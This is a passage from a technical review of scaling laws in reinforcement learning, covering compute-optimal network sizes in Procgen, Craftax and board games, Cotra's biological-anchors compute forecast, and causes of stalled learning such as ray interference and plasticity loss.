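Some of these exponents come from a narrow range of network sizes. In easy FruitBot, the largest network on the fitted frontier is nine times the size of the smallest, although sizes in the whole experiment varied by a factor of 512. The bigger networks reached the limit on interactions before they became the best choice for their compute.

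The choice of metric also affects the exponent. When Hilton and colleagues fitted CoinRun using the fail-to-success ratio instead of intrinsic performance, and excluded data where that ratio was high, the exponent rose from 0.46 to 0.53 in easy mode and from 0.43 to 0.48 in hard mode. When they made the Procgen networks deeper instead of wider, the exponents were between 0.50 and 0.63, with no clear relationship to the results for width.

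One reason for the uncertainty is that a network can be quite far from the best size and still perform nearly as well. With the fitted constants for hard StarPilot, a network twice the best size performs as well as the best network would with 79% of the compute, and the figure for a network half the best size is 80%. A loss equivalent to about a fifth of the compute is easy to miss when returns vary from seed to seed. But if the estimated best size is wrong by a factor of two at one end of a thousandfold range of compute, the exponent shifts by 0.1.

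The training procedure adds to the doubt. Besides using few seeds, Hilton and colleagues took snapshots from long runs, so they had to use one schedule for every budget. A schedule that suits some budgets better than others would distort the exponents. To find a good one, they repeatedly tested whether a larger batch helped, and found that the best batch size grew roughly as E^0.84. They developed this schedule on easy StarPilot, found that it worked on several other Procgen games, and used it for all of them.

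Excluding the start of training matters because the constants change as training goes on. The toy digit task took little enough compute to run with 20 seeds, and Hilton and colleagues fitted its early, middle and late periods separately. α_E was markedly lower in the early and middle periods, especially when the agent did not have to work out which of many earlier actions had led to a reward. Fitting only the early period would therefore have underestimated the gains from further training.

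Hilton and colleagues suggest that more careful measurements might give exponents of about 0.5 in every domain, close to the later figure for language models, but they consider their results inconclusive on this point.

They also fitted the formula together with the curve that converts return into intrinsic performance. The curve could take any shape that never fell, but it had to be the same for every network, so the close fits are good evidence that size and experience trade off in a regular way.

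The study provides less evidence about larger runs. Hilton and colleagues used the formula to calculate that an infinitely wide network learning hard StarPilot would match the final performance of their largest network after about half as many interactions. They could make this forecast because an agent had already reached that performance. They did not hold out their largest networks to test whether results from the smaller ones could predict theirs.

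The formula needs a correction when running the game takes a lot of compute. If simulating one step takes as much compute as running a network with N_e parameters, total compute is proportional to (N + N_e) × E. Hilton and colleagues show that the best network size still approaches the same power law once the network uses much more compute than the simulator. When total compute is small, the best size departs from that law, because using a very small network saves little when simulation takes up most of the compute.

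### Fitting the training settings first

Zheng and colleagues asked which settings to use for a planned run, how large a network to train, and how well the agent would play. They trained agents in StarPilot and Craftax with advantage actor-critic (A2C). In this algorithm, the network both chooses actions and estimates future return, and training makes an action more likely if the result was better than the estimate. The StarPilot agent sees the screen, while the Craftax agent receives a coded description of its surroundings and inventory. The Craftax agent also has a memory because it sees only part of the world at a time.

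Zheng and colleagues first estimated how the best learning rate and batch size change with compute. The best result in a noisy search is often just a lucky one, so they resampled the random seeds 1,000 times at each compute budget, recorded the best settings each time, and fitted power laws to all of them. The best batch size grew with compute to the power 0.39 in StarPilot and 0.26 in Craftax, so with ten times the compute it was about 2.5 times as large in StarPilot and 1.8 times as large in Craftax.

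They tested these laws by fitting them to budgets of up to 10¹⁶ operations and predicting the best settings at 10¹⁷. In StarPilot, the predicted settings gave a mean return of 32.02, compared with 32.3 for the best combination in a full search. In Craftax, they gave 63.46, compared with 64.76. The predicted settings therefore came within about 2% of the best return in both environments.

The trend in the best learning rate for Craftax is less clear. The paper's text gives a small positive exponent, meaning that the best rate rises with compute, and notes that this contradicts common wisdom. But the list of fitted constants gives −0.082, and the settings for the later runs match this negative exponent, with the rate falling from about 0.00087 at 10¹⁵ operations to 0.00049 at 10¹⁹. The text may refer to the first fit, which stopped at 10¹⁶, while the listed constants come from a second fit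 that added budgets of 3×10¹⁶ and 10¹⁷. If so, adding those two budgets reversed the sign. Otherwise, one of the two exponents is a mistake. In either case the trend is weak, and the largest Craftax run extrapolated it to a hundred times the largest compute budget in the search.

### Equal-compute profiles

To find the best network size, Zheng and colleagues used a method from language-model research. They chose a compute budget, trained networks of several sizes until each had used that amount, and plotted performance against size. Since a network can be too small or too large for its budget, performance should rise to a peak and then fall as size increases. They fitted a parabola to the results and took its peak as the best size for that budget. They repeated this at budgets from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations, with ten seeds for each size.

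Size here means the number of operations the network performs per frame during training, where a frame is one observation. The best size grew in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.44 in StarPilot and 0.43 in Craftax. With ten times the compute, the best network therefore performs about 2.7 times as many operations per frame and trains on about 3.7 times as many frames.

At 10¹⁸ operations, ten times the largest budget in the fit, the law overestimated the best network size by 31% in StarPilot and 3% in Craftax. The StarPilot error mattered little, since the network of the predicted size rated only 8 Elo points below the best. In Craftax the gap was 25 points, which a 3% difference in size can hardly explain, so it probably shows roughly how noisy the ratings are.

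For StarPilot, the exponent of 0.44 is lower than the 0.54 and 0.65 that Hilton and colleagues found. The studies use different algorithms, ranges of compute and measures of size, so one cannot directly correct the other. The disagreement has a modest practical effect over small increases in compute. If two researchers agree on the best size at one budget and extrapolate with exponents of 0.44 and 0.54, their recommended sizes differ by a factor of two after a thousandfold increase in compute. By the estimate above, whoever is wrong wastes about a fifth of the budget. After a millionfold increase, the recommended sizes differ by a factor of four and the waste exceeds half the budget.

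### Forecasting performance

Zheng and colleagues used the same runs to fit a performance law, a straight line relating the best Elo rating at each compute budget to the logarithm of compute. Each tenfold increase in compute added 241 points in StarPilot and 224 in Craftax. On the usual Elo scale, an agent with ten times the compute of another would get the higher return on about 80% of levels in StarPilot and 78% in Craftax.

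They also fitted straight lines to mean return, which worked much worse. In StarPilot, the line fitted the small runs but gave a poor forecast at 10¹⁸ operations. In Craftax, the line did not fit even the small runs, and its forecast was far off.

Craftax's scoring helps explain this. *Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) describes 65 achievements worth 1, 3, 5 or 8 points each, with small penalties for taking damage. In the first version, every achievement was worth one point, but agents that entered the dungeon usually died quickly and learned to stay out of it, so the designers raised the value of the harder achievements. An agent's return therefore depends partly on point values the designers chose to encourage exploration, and there is no reason to expect that return to follow a straight line.

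In StarPilot, the cause may be a limit on the score. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents for 8 billion steps and judged the result very close to optimal, with a mean return of 35 in hard mode and 64 in easy mode. If the return of 32.3 at 10¹⁷ operations comes from hard mode, that agent had little left to gain, and no rising straight line could have fit for long. A curve that levels off might have predicted mean return better. The comparison shows only that Elo extrapolates better than mean return when both must follow a straight line, not that mean return is unpredictable.

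### The record in Craftax

Zheng and colleagues' largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, with the network size and settings calculated from their scaling laws. The Craftax agent earned 54.0% of the maximum reward. The previous best published score was 20.6%, from Hamon's *transformerXL_PPO_JAX* (2024), a program that trains a transformer with PPO. A version of that transformer with 5 million parameters had been the first agent to reach the game's third level, the sewers.

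The new agent trained on 135 billion frames, compared with 4 billion for the earlier record, so the improvement doesn't measure how much the laws contributed. Zheng and colleagues say they aimed to make the best use of compute, not of data. Their results at a smaller budget make the gap in data look less decisive. At 10¹⁷ operations, the return was 64.76, about 29% of Craftax's maximum of 226. According to their size law, the best network for that budget would have trained on roughly 10 billion frames.

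Matthews and colleagues trained an agent with memory for 1 billion steps, and its reward was still climbing at the end. Training for 10 billion steps barely improved performance, and the agent still did not reach the second floor below ground. In both runs, the reward rose faster near the end, starting from about the same reward value. They attributed this faster rise to the falling learning rate.

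The end of the shorter run's curve suggested further gains that did not occur. Zheng and colleagues' agent did much better with a similar number of frames, though the comparison is loose because the algorithms and networks differ. The plateau was probably a limit of one training setup and not of Craftax. This is also a reason to prefer separate runs for each budget, because the slope at the end of a run can reflect the learning-rate schedule more than what further training would achieve.

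### The shortfall at 10¹⁹ operations

| | StarPilot | Craftax |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted gain in Elo for ten times the compute | 241 | 224 |
| Forecast at 10¹⁸ | 1,151.5 | 2,043.0 |
| Best result at 10¹⁸ | 1,110.7 | 2,087.5 |
| Result at 10¹⁸ with the predicted network size | 1,102.6 | 2,062.8 |
| Forecast at 10¹⁹ | 1,392.5 | 2,266.8 |
| Result at 10¹⁹ with the predicted network size | 1,312.3 | 2,185.9 |

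At 10¹⁸ operations, the StarPilot agent scored about 41 points below its forecast and the Craftax agent about 45 points above. At 10¹⁹, both scored about 80 points below. Zheng and colleagues describe forecasts over this distance as reliable, which is true in the sense that both agents made more than four-fifths of the predicted gain, measured from the fitted line at 10¹⁷.

The fit looks weaker over the last step, from 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹. The StarPilot agent gained about 202 points, reasonably close to the fitted 241, but the Craftax agent gained about 98, less than half of the fitted 224. The Craftax figure is the difference between the best of several network sizes at 10¹⁸ and the only size tried at 10¹⁹. A fairer comparison uses the predicted size at both budgets and gives a gain of 123 points, still only 55% of the fitted gain.

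Noise could explain part of this. The line was fitted to five compute budgets spanning a hundredfold range, and Zheng and colleagues extended it another hundredfold. If each measurement has an independent error of similar size, the gap between forecast and result at 10¹⁹ is typically about 2.2 times that error. An error of 20 points is plausible, given the 25-point difference between nearly identical Craftax networks, and would make the forecast typically miss by about 44 points. A miss of 80 points would then be unusual but not extraordinary, though it happened in both games.

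A poor configuration is another possible cause, since the researchers could try only one at 10¹⁹. To explain 80 points, it would have to waste more than half of the compute. A wrong network size alone is unlikely to waste that much. With the constants that Hilton and colleagues fitted for hard StarPilot, the network would have to be about three and a half times too large or too small, whereas the size errors at 10¹⁸ were 31% and 3%.

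The learning rate and batch size are more plausible causes. Zheng and colleagues did not tune either beyond 10¹⁷. If the best learning rate for Craftax stays constant, the largest run used a rate only slightly more than half the best value.

The ratings may also become compressed at the top of the league. An agent 900 points ahead should win more than 99% of levels, so comparisons with much weaker agents reveal little about how strong it is. If bad luck occasionally ruins a level even for an excellent agent, its win rate will stay below 99% and its fitted rating will be too low. The agents trained with 10¹⁹ operations were the strongest in the league, so they had no better opponents to help estimate their ratings.

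The bend in the curve may also be real. In StarPilot, the agent might be approaching the highest possible score, where its lead over slightly weaker agents must stop growing. That explanation doesn't work for Craftax, where the agent earned only 54% of the maximum reward. Progress there might slow because each new floor brings different enemies and needs different equipment, so skills from the upper floors help less. The published results don't show whether the bend is real or comes from bad settings or compressed ratings.

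A search over a few learning rates at 10¹⁹ would show whether the settings caused the slowdown, and a Craftax run at 10²⁰ would show whether it lasts. The original law predicts about 2,490 points at that budget. If the agent continues to gain only 98 to 123 points for each tenfold increase in budget, it will reach about 2,300. That gap of nearly 200 points would be hard to attribute to noise.

### One game at a time

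Both studies support the claims that performance improves with scale within a single game and that the best network size follows a simple rule over the range tested. Forecasts of performance were tested with only one algorithm on two games, and the longest-range forecast missed by about 80 points. Zheng and colleagues note that other kinds of algorithm may behave differently.

Each game also needed its own constants. The size exponents for StarPilot and Craftax are almost equal, but at 10¹⁸ operations the best StarPilot network used about 14 times as much computation per frame as the best Craftax network. The researchers could not have used the law for one game to choose the network size for the other, so a new game would require a new set of small runs.

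Neither study trained a single agent across many environments. New seeds changed only the levels. The fitted laws relate performance to network size, experience and compute, but don't include the number of environments.

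## How much more training does a harder environment need?

The law for the best network size N at a compute budget C has a coefficient, k, as well as the exponent a:

N = k·C^a

Two games can have the same exponent, a, but different coefficients, k. If a is 0.5 in both StarPilot and a new game but k is ten times smaller in the new one, the new game needs a hundred times the compute before the same network is the best choice. Forecasts for harder environments therefore depend on how a and k change with difficulty.

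### A longer horizon for the same task

One way to study difficulty is to change a single feature of a task and leave the rest alone. Hilton and colleagues did this with their toy digit task, where every reward is immediate. They made the training algorithm behave as if rewards might be delayed. The algorithm credits each answer with the points that follow it, and multiplies the credit by a discount rate γ for every step of delay. They set

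γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1)

where h is the horizon length, and varied h from 1 to 256. When h is 1, γ is 0, and each answer gets credit only for its own point. When h is 256, γ is about 0.992, so an answer also gets credit for points from the next few hundred digits, which it did nothing to earn. The digits are no harder to recognise, but the feedback is much noisier.

The amount of noise follows from the discount rate. If each reward has variance v and the rewards are independent, the discounted sum of later rewards has variance

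(γ² + γ⁴ + γ⁶ + …)·v = v·γ²/(1 − γ²) = (v/4)·(h + 1/h − 2)

The agent can learn the average of these later rewards and subtract it, but it cannot predict their fluctuations. These carry over into the gradient, the estimate of how each parameter should change. Its variance is approximately

Σ + Π·(h + 1/h − 2)

Here Σ is the variance the task has even at a horizon of one step, and Π measures the effect of misplaced credit. Except at very short horizons, 1/h is negligible, so the variance is linear in h, with an intercept.

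A batch c times as large cancels a c-fold increase in variance, so the number of interactions needed to reach a given standard should follow the same kind of line. Hilton and colleagues counted the interactions each network needed for 99% accuracy, and the counts closely matched the prediction. The fit was worse for large networks and short horizons. At the shortest horizons, the count even fell as h rose, which they suspect was due to poorly chosen training settings.

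According to this theory, once h is large, increasing it further raises the compute for every network size by the same factor, so k changes and a does not. The measured exponent fell, however, from 0.80 at a horizon of 1 to 0.66 at 256. Hilton and colleagues think the long-horizon figures are too low because their larger networks hadn't trained for long enough to reach the compute-efficient frontier. That explanation is reasonable, but it means the constant exponent is supported more by theory than by measurement.

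The intercept also mattered a great deal. According to the published constants, lengthening the horizon 256-fold raised the compute at which a network of a given size is the best choice by only about two to five times, for networks of 62,000 to 987,000 parameters. At short horizons, most of the compute went to learning to recognise digits.

The derivation assumes that time steps are independent, which is true of the digit task but not of most environments. It therefore leaves out exploration, because the agent never has to discover a long sequence of actions before it gets a reward. In Craftax, by contrast, an agent that never makes a pickaxe gets no experience of mining iron, and a larger batch of the same experience would not help.

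### The same network in different environments

The amount of training needed can vary far more between environments than it does with the horizon in the digit task. Hilton and colleagues found similar exponents for Dota 2 and for digits with a horizon of 1, but a network of the same size has to train about 2,000 times longer on Dota 2 to be compute-efficient. For comparison, they cite earlier work in which models of small images needed about 20 times as much training as language models.

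Their fitted constants also give figures for a network of 100,000 parameters in several environments:

| Environment | Compute at which this size is best (digits, horizon 1 = 1) | Interactions used |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, horizon 1 | 1 | 11 million |
| Digits, horizon 256 | 2.5 | 29 million |
| StarPilot, hard | 245 | 31 million |
| CoinRun, hard | 175 | 22 million |
| CoinRun, easy | 760 | 97 million |
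| Dota 2, one against one | 2,000 | 69 billion |

Much of the gap in compute between digits and the Procgen games comes from the networks. The Procgen network reuses its parameters many times across each picture, so it performs about 2,100 operations per parameter per interaction, compared with 24 for digits and 8 for Dota 2. Measured in interactions, StarPilot needs about three times as much training as digits. Dota 2 needs about 6,000 times as much as digits, a larger gap than in compute, so the type of network cannot explain it.

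The CoinRun rows show that the coefficient is not a simple measure of difficulty. The network becomes the best choice sooner in hard mode than in easy mode, presumably because a larger network is worth the extra compute sooner there. Hilton and colleagues suggest that people call a game easy when a near-perfect score takes little compute, even if the last few points take a lot more.

"Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning" gives horizon length as a plausible reason for the gap between digits and Dota 2. Horizon here means more than the discount rate. It may be the delay between a reward and the actions that the agent is currently learning. This delay could grow during training, as the agent moves from skills with quick feedback to those with slow feedback. If so, difficulty might change the exponent as well as the coefficient. The digit experiment can't test this, because its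 horizon stays fixed throughout each run.

### Larger boards in Hex

The board game Hex offers a cleaner way to vary difficulty, since a larger board makes the game harder without changing its rules. Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9 cells using AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns by playing against itself. Before each move, the network guides a search through possible continuations, and it later learns from the stronger play the search produces.

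On the rising part of the curve, Jones's fitted law for the best rating at each compute budget is

Elo = 510·log₁₀C − 430·n − 4,400

where n is the length of the board's side and perfect play has a rating of zero. Ten times the compute adds about 500 points on any board, and each extra row and column takes away 430 points at the same compute. Setting Elo to zero gives the compute for perfect play, which grows by a factor of 10^(430/510), or about 7, with each step in board size. A 9-by-9 board has nine times as many cells as a 3-by-3 board, but perfect play on it takes more than 100,000 times as much compute.

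The compute needed to start improving on random play grows more slowly than the compute needed for perfect play. Jones writes that it grows fourfold with each step in board size, but his fitted constants imply a factor of about two. Either way, the rising part of the curve gets longer as the board grows, because there is more skill to gain between random and perfect play.

Jones also fitted the law to small boards only and used it to predict the curves for larger ones. The error shrank exponentially as he added more boards to the fit. This is good evidence that the effect of difficulty can be predictable, at least when one number controls the difficulty. Meulemans and colleagues knew of no other study in 2021 that related an agent's performance to the size of its problem in this way. Jones saw no sudden jumps with either compute or board size, but cautioned that this might be specific to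 Hex and its simple rules.

### From one board game to another

Separate games are harder to compare because no single number like board size connects them. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and Pentago, with six seeds per configuration. In Pentago, players try to line up five pieces, and they rotate a quarter of the board after each placement. A player has up to 288 possible moves per turn, versus at most 7 in Connect Four, but the average Pentago game is shorter, at 17 turns instead of 25.

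They converted Elo ratings into playing strength, s, defined so that a player of strength s₁ has an expected score of s₁/(s₁ + s₂) against a player of strength s₂. Elo is 400·log₁₀s, so if Elo changes linearly with the logarithm of compute, strength follows a power law in compute. They also measured a third game, Oware, in which players move seeds between pits and capture them.

| Exponent | Connect Four | Pentago | Oware |
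|---|---|---|---|
| Strength against network size, with ample training | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Strength against compute, at the best size | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Best size against compute | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.49 |

The last row follows from the other two. In Connect Four, strength grows as N^0.88 and, along the frontier, as C^0.55, so the best N grows as C^(0.55/0.88).

Connect Four and Pentago share a coefficient as well as an exponent, since the best network sizes for both games fall on one line. Pentago has forty times as many possible moves, but this did not visibly shift the line. Neumann and Gros suggest that some class of games may have common exponents, but nobody knows what defines the class. Hex doesn't seem to belong to it, since they calculate that Jones's results for Hex imply a compute exponent of about 1.3, more than twice theirs. They suggest that the difference may come from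 the type of game, or from Jones making his networks deeper as well as wider.

Neumann and Gros also extended their lines to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, the DeepMind systems that mastered Go and chess. The line for Connect Four and Pentago implies that those systems' networks were up to a hundred times too small for their training compute, while the Oware line implies a much smaller shortfall. They warn that the lines may not apply to these systems, because Go and chess are much larger games and the networks are of a different type.

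The Oware figures cover only small and medium networks, because the largest ones played worse than smaller ones. In 2022, Neumann and Gros suspected that this was due to the format of the network's input and the lack of a check that each new version could beat the last. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) reports the same reversal in Checkers and offers another explanation. Pieces leave the board in both games, so many different games end in the same few nearly empty positions. These positions are among the most frequent in training, although a search can solve them with little help from the network.

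Larger Oware networks predicted these endings better and openings worse. The largest network improved on openings at first, then got worse at them late in training. Neumann and Gros think it forgot the openings because the estimated values of those positions keep shifting during training, whereas the value of an ending is nearly fixed. This remains a hypothesis, since removing late turns from the training data did not solve the problem. Agents with different training settings reached higher ratings, so the reversal did not occur because play was already perfect. A constant fitted to small networks in one game can therefore stop applying at a larger size that results from the small networks don't predict.

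### Forecasts of the compute for advanced AI

These constants matter beyond games because forecasters have used scaling laws to estimate how much compute it would take to train an AI system that could transform the economy. The best-known attempt is by Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, which uses the human brain as a guide to the size of such a system. In her main family of scenarios, training compute is

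F × H × K·P^α

F is the number of operations the system performs per subjective second, meaning a second of work at human speed. P is its number of parameters, and K·P^α is the number of samples it needs, with K and α taken from scaling laws. Her central estimates are 10¹⁶ for F and 3×10¹⁴ for P.

H is the effective horizon length, which Cotra defined as how much data the system must process, on average, before it is clear whether a small change to it has helped or hurt (quoted in AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*). It need not equal the length of the task. Cotra expected a system that answers customer calls to have a horizon much shorter than a call, because most of what it has to learn is how to produce sensible sentences. For a transformative system, she considered anything from one second to several years plausible, and she called H her biggest source of uncertainty. Her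 median estimates of training compute ran from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ operations, depending on H.

The formula makes compute proportional to H, whereas the digit task result has an intercept. Multiplying that task's compute by 256 would have overestimated the increase by a factor of roughly 50 to 100. Hilton and colleagues therefore see their result as refining Cotra's assumption, though her H also covers rare and noisy rewards, which they did not test.

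Agreeing on the exponent does little to narrow such a forecast. Suppose the best network size grows as C^0.5, where C is compute, as measurements for language models suggest. Going from a million parameters to 3×10¹⁴ then takes about 10¹⁷ times as much compute, whatever the starting compute. But if the starting compute is 2,000 times higher for a task like Dota 2 than for digits, the final compute is also 2,000 times higher, however precisely the exponent is known. For comparison, using 0.54 instead of 0.5 lowers the forecast by a factor of about 18.

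However, the exponents for agents are not that well known. In the environments Hilton and colleagues studied, they range from about 0.4 to 0.8. Over the same distance, those two values give answers more than ten orders of magnitude apart. Hilton and colleagues point out that Cotra's method is particularly sensitive to the exponent because it extrapolates so far.

According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), two later models, Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch's GATE, estimate the required compute the same way Cotra did. Sources disagree about how much the horizon mattered in practice. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, attributes the forecast's late date mainly to its assumption that algorithms would improve by 30% a year instead of about 200%. It argues that the shortest and longest horizons roughly cancelled out in Cotra's average.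 A reply, *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors*, counters that estimating the required compute is the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong.

According to the retrospective, effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra compute, grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, compared with 3.6 in Cotra's forecast. The seven orders of magnitude between her lowest and highest medians would take about 13 years to cross at the forecast rate and about 7 at the actual rate.

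## When do larger agents or longer training make performance stall or fall?

The scaling laws described so far imply that an agent does better with more compute, provided researchers divide it sensibly between network size and experience. But the largest Oware networks played worse than smaller ones, and in Craftax a larger network temporarily fell behind a smaller one. Some agents gradually lose the ability to learn, and others fail outright when researchers enlarge their networks.

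### How an agent's own experience can disrupt learning

An agent's training data changes with its policy, so an agent that starts to avoid enemies gets less practice at fighting them and may lose the skill. Policies can also change very quickly. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues studied agents that choose the action with the highest estimated return. In a typical setup, the preferred action changed in a large fraction of states within a few updates.

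Many agents also learn from their own estimates. A Q-network estimates Q(s, a), the future return from taking action a in state s. Training reduces the squared temporal-difference (TD) error,

(r + γ·Q̄(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))²

where r is the reward, γ is the discount rate, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and Q̄ is usually a slightly older copy of the same network. The target, r + γ·Q̄(s′, a′), therefore contains one of the network's own estimates, a practice called bootstrapping. If γ is 0.99 and that estimate is 10 points too high, the target is 9.9 points too high, and training passes the error back to earlier states.

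Bootstrapping is riskiest when combined with off-policy learning, which uses data from a policy other than the current one, and a network that generalises between states. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) explains that value estimates can then grow without limit. It also notes that several successful algorithms combine all three features, so the theory doesn't fully explain when learning fails.

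An agent can also receive no reward until it finds a skill. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyses this mathematically for language models that learn from reward on a mixture of short and long problems. If each length is only moderately harder than the last, the model starts solving longer problems while still improving on shorter ones, and it progresses steadily. If the gap is large, the model must first master the shorter problems almost completely, so its performance plateaus for a long time and then jumps. The theorems concern a simplified model, not game-playing agents, but they show how the gaps in difficulty can determine whether performance improves smoothly.

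### The reversal in Craftax

Zheng and colleagues compared two network sizes in Craftax at small compute budgets. The larger network did better at 10¹⁴ operations, worse at 3×10¹⁴, and better again at 10¹⁵. They believe the cause is how the game unlocks each floor. On most floors, the player has to defeat at least eight enemies to open the way down. On the first floor, the entrance to the dungeon is always open, so fighting there earns reward but isn't necessary. The entrance is inside a mountain, surrounded by stone, and reaching it is harder than defeating enemies.

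They conjecture that agents first learn to fight, then give up fighting when they learn to enter the dungeon. If so, the agents can reuse their existing capacity instead of needing more to keep both skills, and the larger network's extra parameters bring little benefit. Meanwhile, the smaller network trains on more of the game for the same compute.

The agents' achievements in the game support part of this account. Up to 10¹⁴ operations, agents of either size rarely entered the dungeon and progressed mostly by fighting better. At 3×10¹⁴, they had learned to enter it and were avoiding fights. This change in behaviour coincides with the smaller network's lead, but that doesn't show that spare capacity caused the lead. The comparison also involves only two sizes and five random seeds, and the smaller network leads at only one of the three budgets.

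Poor tuning is a less likely explanation, because the comparison uses each network size's best performance at each budget. The game's rules may also explain why the larger network recovers, though nobody has tested this idea. Once inside the dungeon, an agent needs to defeat eight enemies to go further, so it would benefit from both skills.

The reversal is easy to miss in the overall Craftax trend, which covers only the budgets above it. Zheng and colleagues left the 10¹⁴ budget out of their fits for learning rate and batch size because of the reversal, and they fitted their law for the best network size only to budgets of 10¹⁵ and above.

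### Ray interference

Zheng and colleagues compare the reversal to ray interference, a problem that Schaul, Borsa and colleagues identified in agents that learn several things at once (*Ray Interference*, 2019). The problem combines negative interference, in which learning one skill makes another worse because both use the same parameters, with a link between performance and learning. An agent that performs a skill badly earns little reward from it and so learns little about it.

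Their smallest example has two situations and two actions, with a different correct action in each situation. Let J₁ and J₂ be the agent's chances of choosing correctly in the two situations. The network has separate parameters for each situation and a shared one that makes the first action more likely in both. If u₁ = J₁(1 − J₁) and u₂ = J₂(1 − J₂), the rates of improvement are

dJ₁/dt = u₁(2u₁ − u₂)

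dJ₂/dt = u₂(2u₂ − u₁)

The negative terms come from the shared parameter. Suppose the agent starts with J₁ = 0.1 and J₂ = 0.01. J₁ then rises at a rate of 0.015, while J₂ falls at 0.0007. Even if J₂ were still 0.01 when J₁ reached 0.99, the total would be rising at only 0.0002, more than 600 times slower than when both chances are 0.5. This is because the agent has almost nothing left to learn in the first situation and hardly ever earns a reward in the second. Its learning curve rises, stays flat for a long time, and rises again.

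The plateau disappears if a teacher shows the agent the correct action each time, even though the parameters interfere just as much. It also disappears if the agent uses a separate network for each situation or gathers its data by acting at random. When Schaul and colleagues increased the number of situations to eight, most learning curves flattened after the agent had learned about three of them. After that, the agent learned one new situation at a time, and each plateau was exponentially longer than the last. Averaging over many runs tends to hide these plateaus.

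The resemblance to Craftax is only partial. In the two-situation example, the agent could choose correctly in both situations, and the conflict comes entirely from the shared parameter. In Craftax, fighting takes time and reduces health, so an agent that heads for the dungeon may have good reason to avoid enemies, whatever its network. Ray interference also doesn't explain why a larger network would fall behind. Schaul and colleagues suggest changing a network's capacity or structure to reduce interference.

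Several experiments could test the explanation for Craftax:

- Researchers could change the game so that the player also has to defeat eight enemies to enter the dungeon. If the conjecture is right, agents should keep fighting and the larger network should keep its lead at 3×10¹⁴ operations.
- They could train the larger network on as many frames as the smaller one saw at that budget. If it then did at least as well, the amount of data would explain much of its deficit.
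- To test for interference, Schaul and colleagues recommend training a separate network for each skill on the same fixed data. They also suggest using more off-policy data, which weakens the link between performance and learning. If the stall disappeared, ray interference would be a likely cause.

### Earlier failures of larger networks

Cobbe and colleagues found that wider networks learned faster on Procgen, but they used PPO, which trains the policy directly. Enlarging the network has worked less well in methods that rely on Q-networks. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (Fu, Rybkin and colleagues, 2025) cites studies from 2021 to 2024 in which simply enlarging the network often made training diverge. This is partly why Q-networks usually stayed small, often with only a few layers.

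Researchers have found several partial remedies. *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network on a similar scale, and residual connections, which let signals skip layers. Other remedies divide the network into specialised parts, gradually remove connections during training, or train the network to classify returns instead of predicting a single number. The paper still describes enlarging networks without losing performance as a challenge.

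Longer training can cause plasticity loss, in which a network gradually becomes less able to learn. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes three mechanisms that can occur separately: some neurons stop responding to any input, the weights grow very large, and the network's internal features become less varied. The survey also describes a 2022 experiment by Nikishin and colleagues on soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm in which a Q-network (the critic) guides a policy network (the actor). After 100 steps of excessive updates at the start, the agent performed worse for hundreds of thousands of later steps. Resetting the last layers can help, because the agent keeps its stored experience but relearns from it without the early bias.

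*The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) derives two causes of plasticity loss from the way an agent's training data changes. It proposes a remedy called sample weight decay, which made learning more stable and improved performance in its experiments.

### Ten tasks and fifty tasks

Training on more tasks may also protect plasticity. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling* (McLean, Chatzaroulas et al., 2025) studied this in Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as closing a door or moving an object to a target. The researchers trained SAC agents on 10 or 50 tasks, with ten random seeds each, and told the agent which task it was doing.

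McLean and colleagues compared three specialised network designs with a plain network of three hidden layers, widened to have about as many parameters as the specialised ones. The plain network matched or beat them, which suggests that much of the specialised designs' apparent benefit came from their size. The experiment compares only the networks, not the complete methods, because it left out extra training techniques that two of the designs normally use. Widening the plain network improved performance with diminishing returns, and adding a fourth hidden layer brought no further gain.

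McLean and colleagues found that performance depended more on the critic's size than the actor's. With the critic kept at 1,024 neurons per layer, shrinking the actor to 400 or even 200 had little effect, but shrinking the critic while keeping the actor at 1,024 made performance much worse. This is probably because the critic has to estimate returns for every task.

Among networks trained on 10 tasks, larger ones had a higher share of dormant neurons, which stay almost inactive whatever the input. The share was highest in the widest network, which had 4,096 neurons per layer. With 50 tasks, even the largest networks had almost no dormant neurons. Results with 25 tasks helped confirm that training large networks on more tasks reduces dormancy. McLean and colleagues suggest that a large network needs enough variety to keep its neurons in use.

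However, dormant neurons are only an indirect measure of plasticity. The larger networks did better on 10 tasks despite having more dormant neurons, and McLean and colleagues did not test whether those networks were worse at learning a new task. Meta-World is also a fairly easy test because its tasks are short, similar, and give frequent rewards. Object and goal positions vary within each task, so some of the protection may come from that variation rather than the number of tasks.

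### What restores scaling in value-based methods

Some failures happen because researchers change one setting and leave the others alone. In *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025) studied the update-to-data ratio, σ, the number of training updates for each new interaction. A high σ gets more learning out of each interaction but can lead to overfitting and plasticity loss. Across 12 robot-control tasks, they found that the best batch size and learning rate both fell roughly as power laws in σ. A smaller batch reduces how often the network trains on the same stored data, and a lower learning rate slows the growth of its weights.

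With these settings, the number of interactions needed to reach a chosen return followed

D(σ) = D_min + (b/σ)^α

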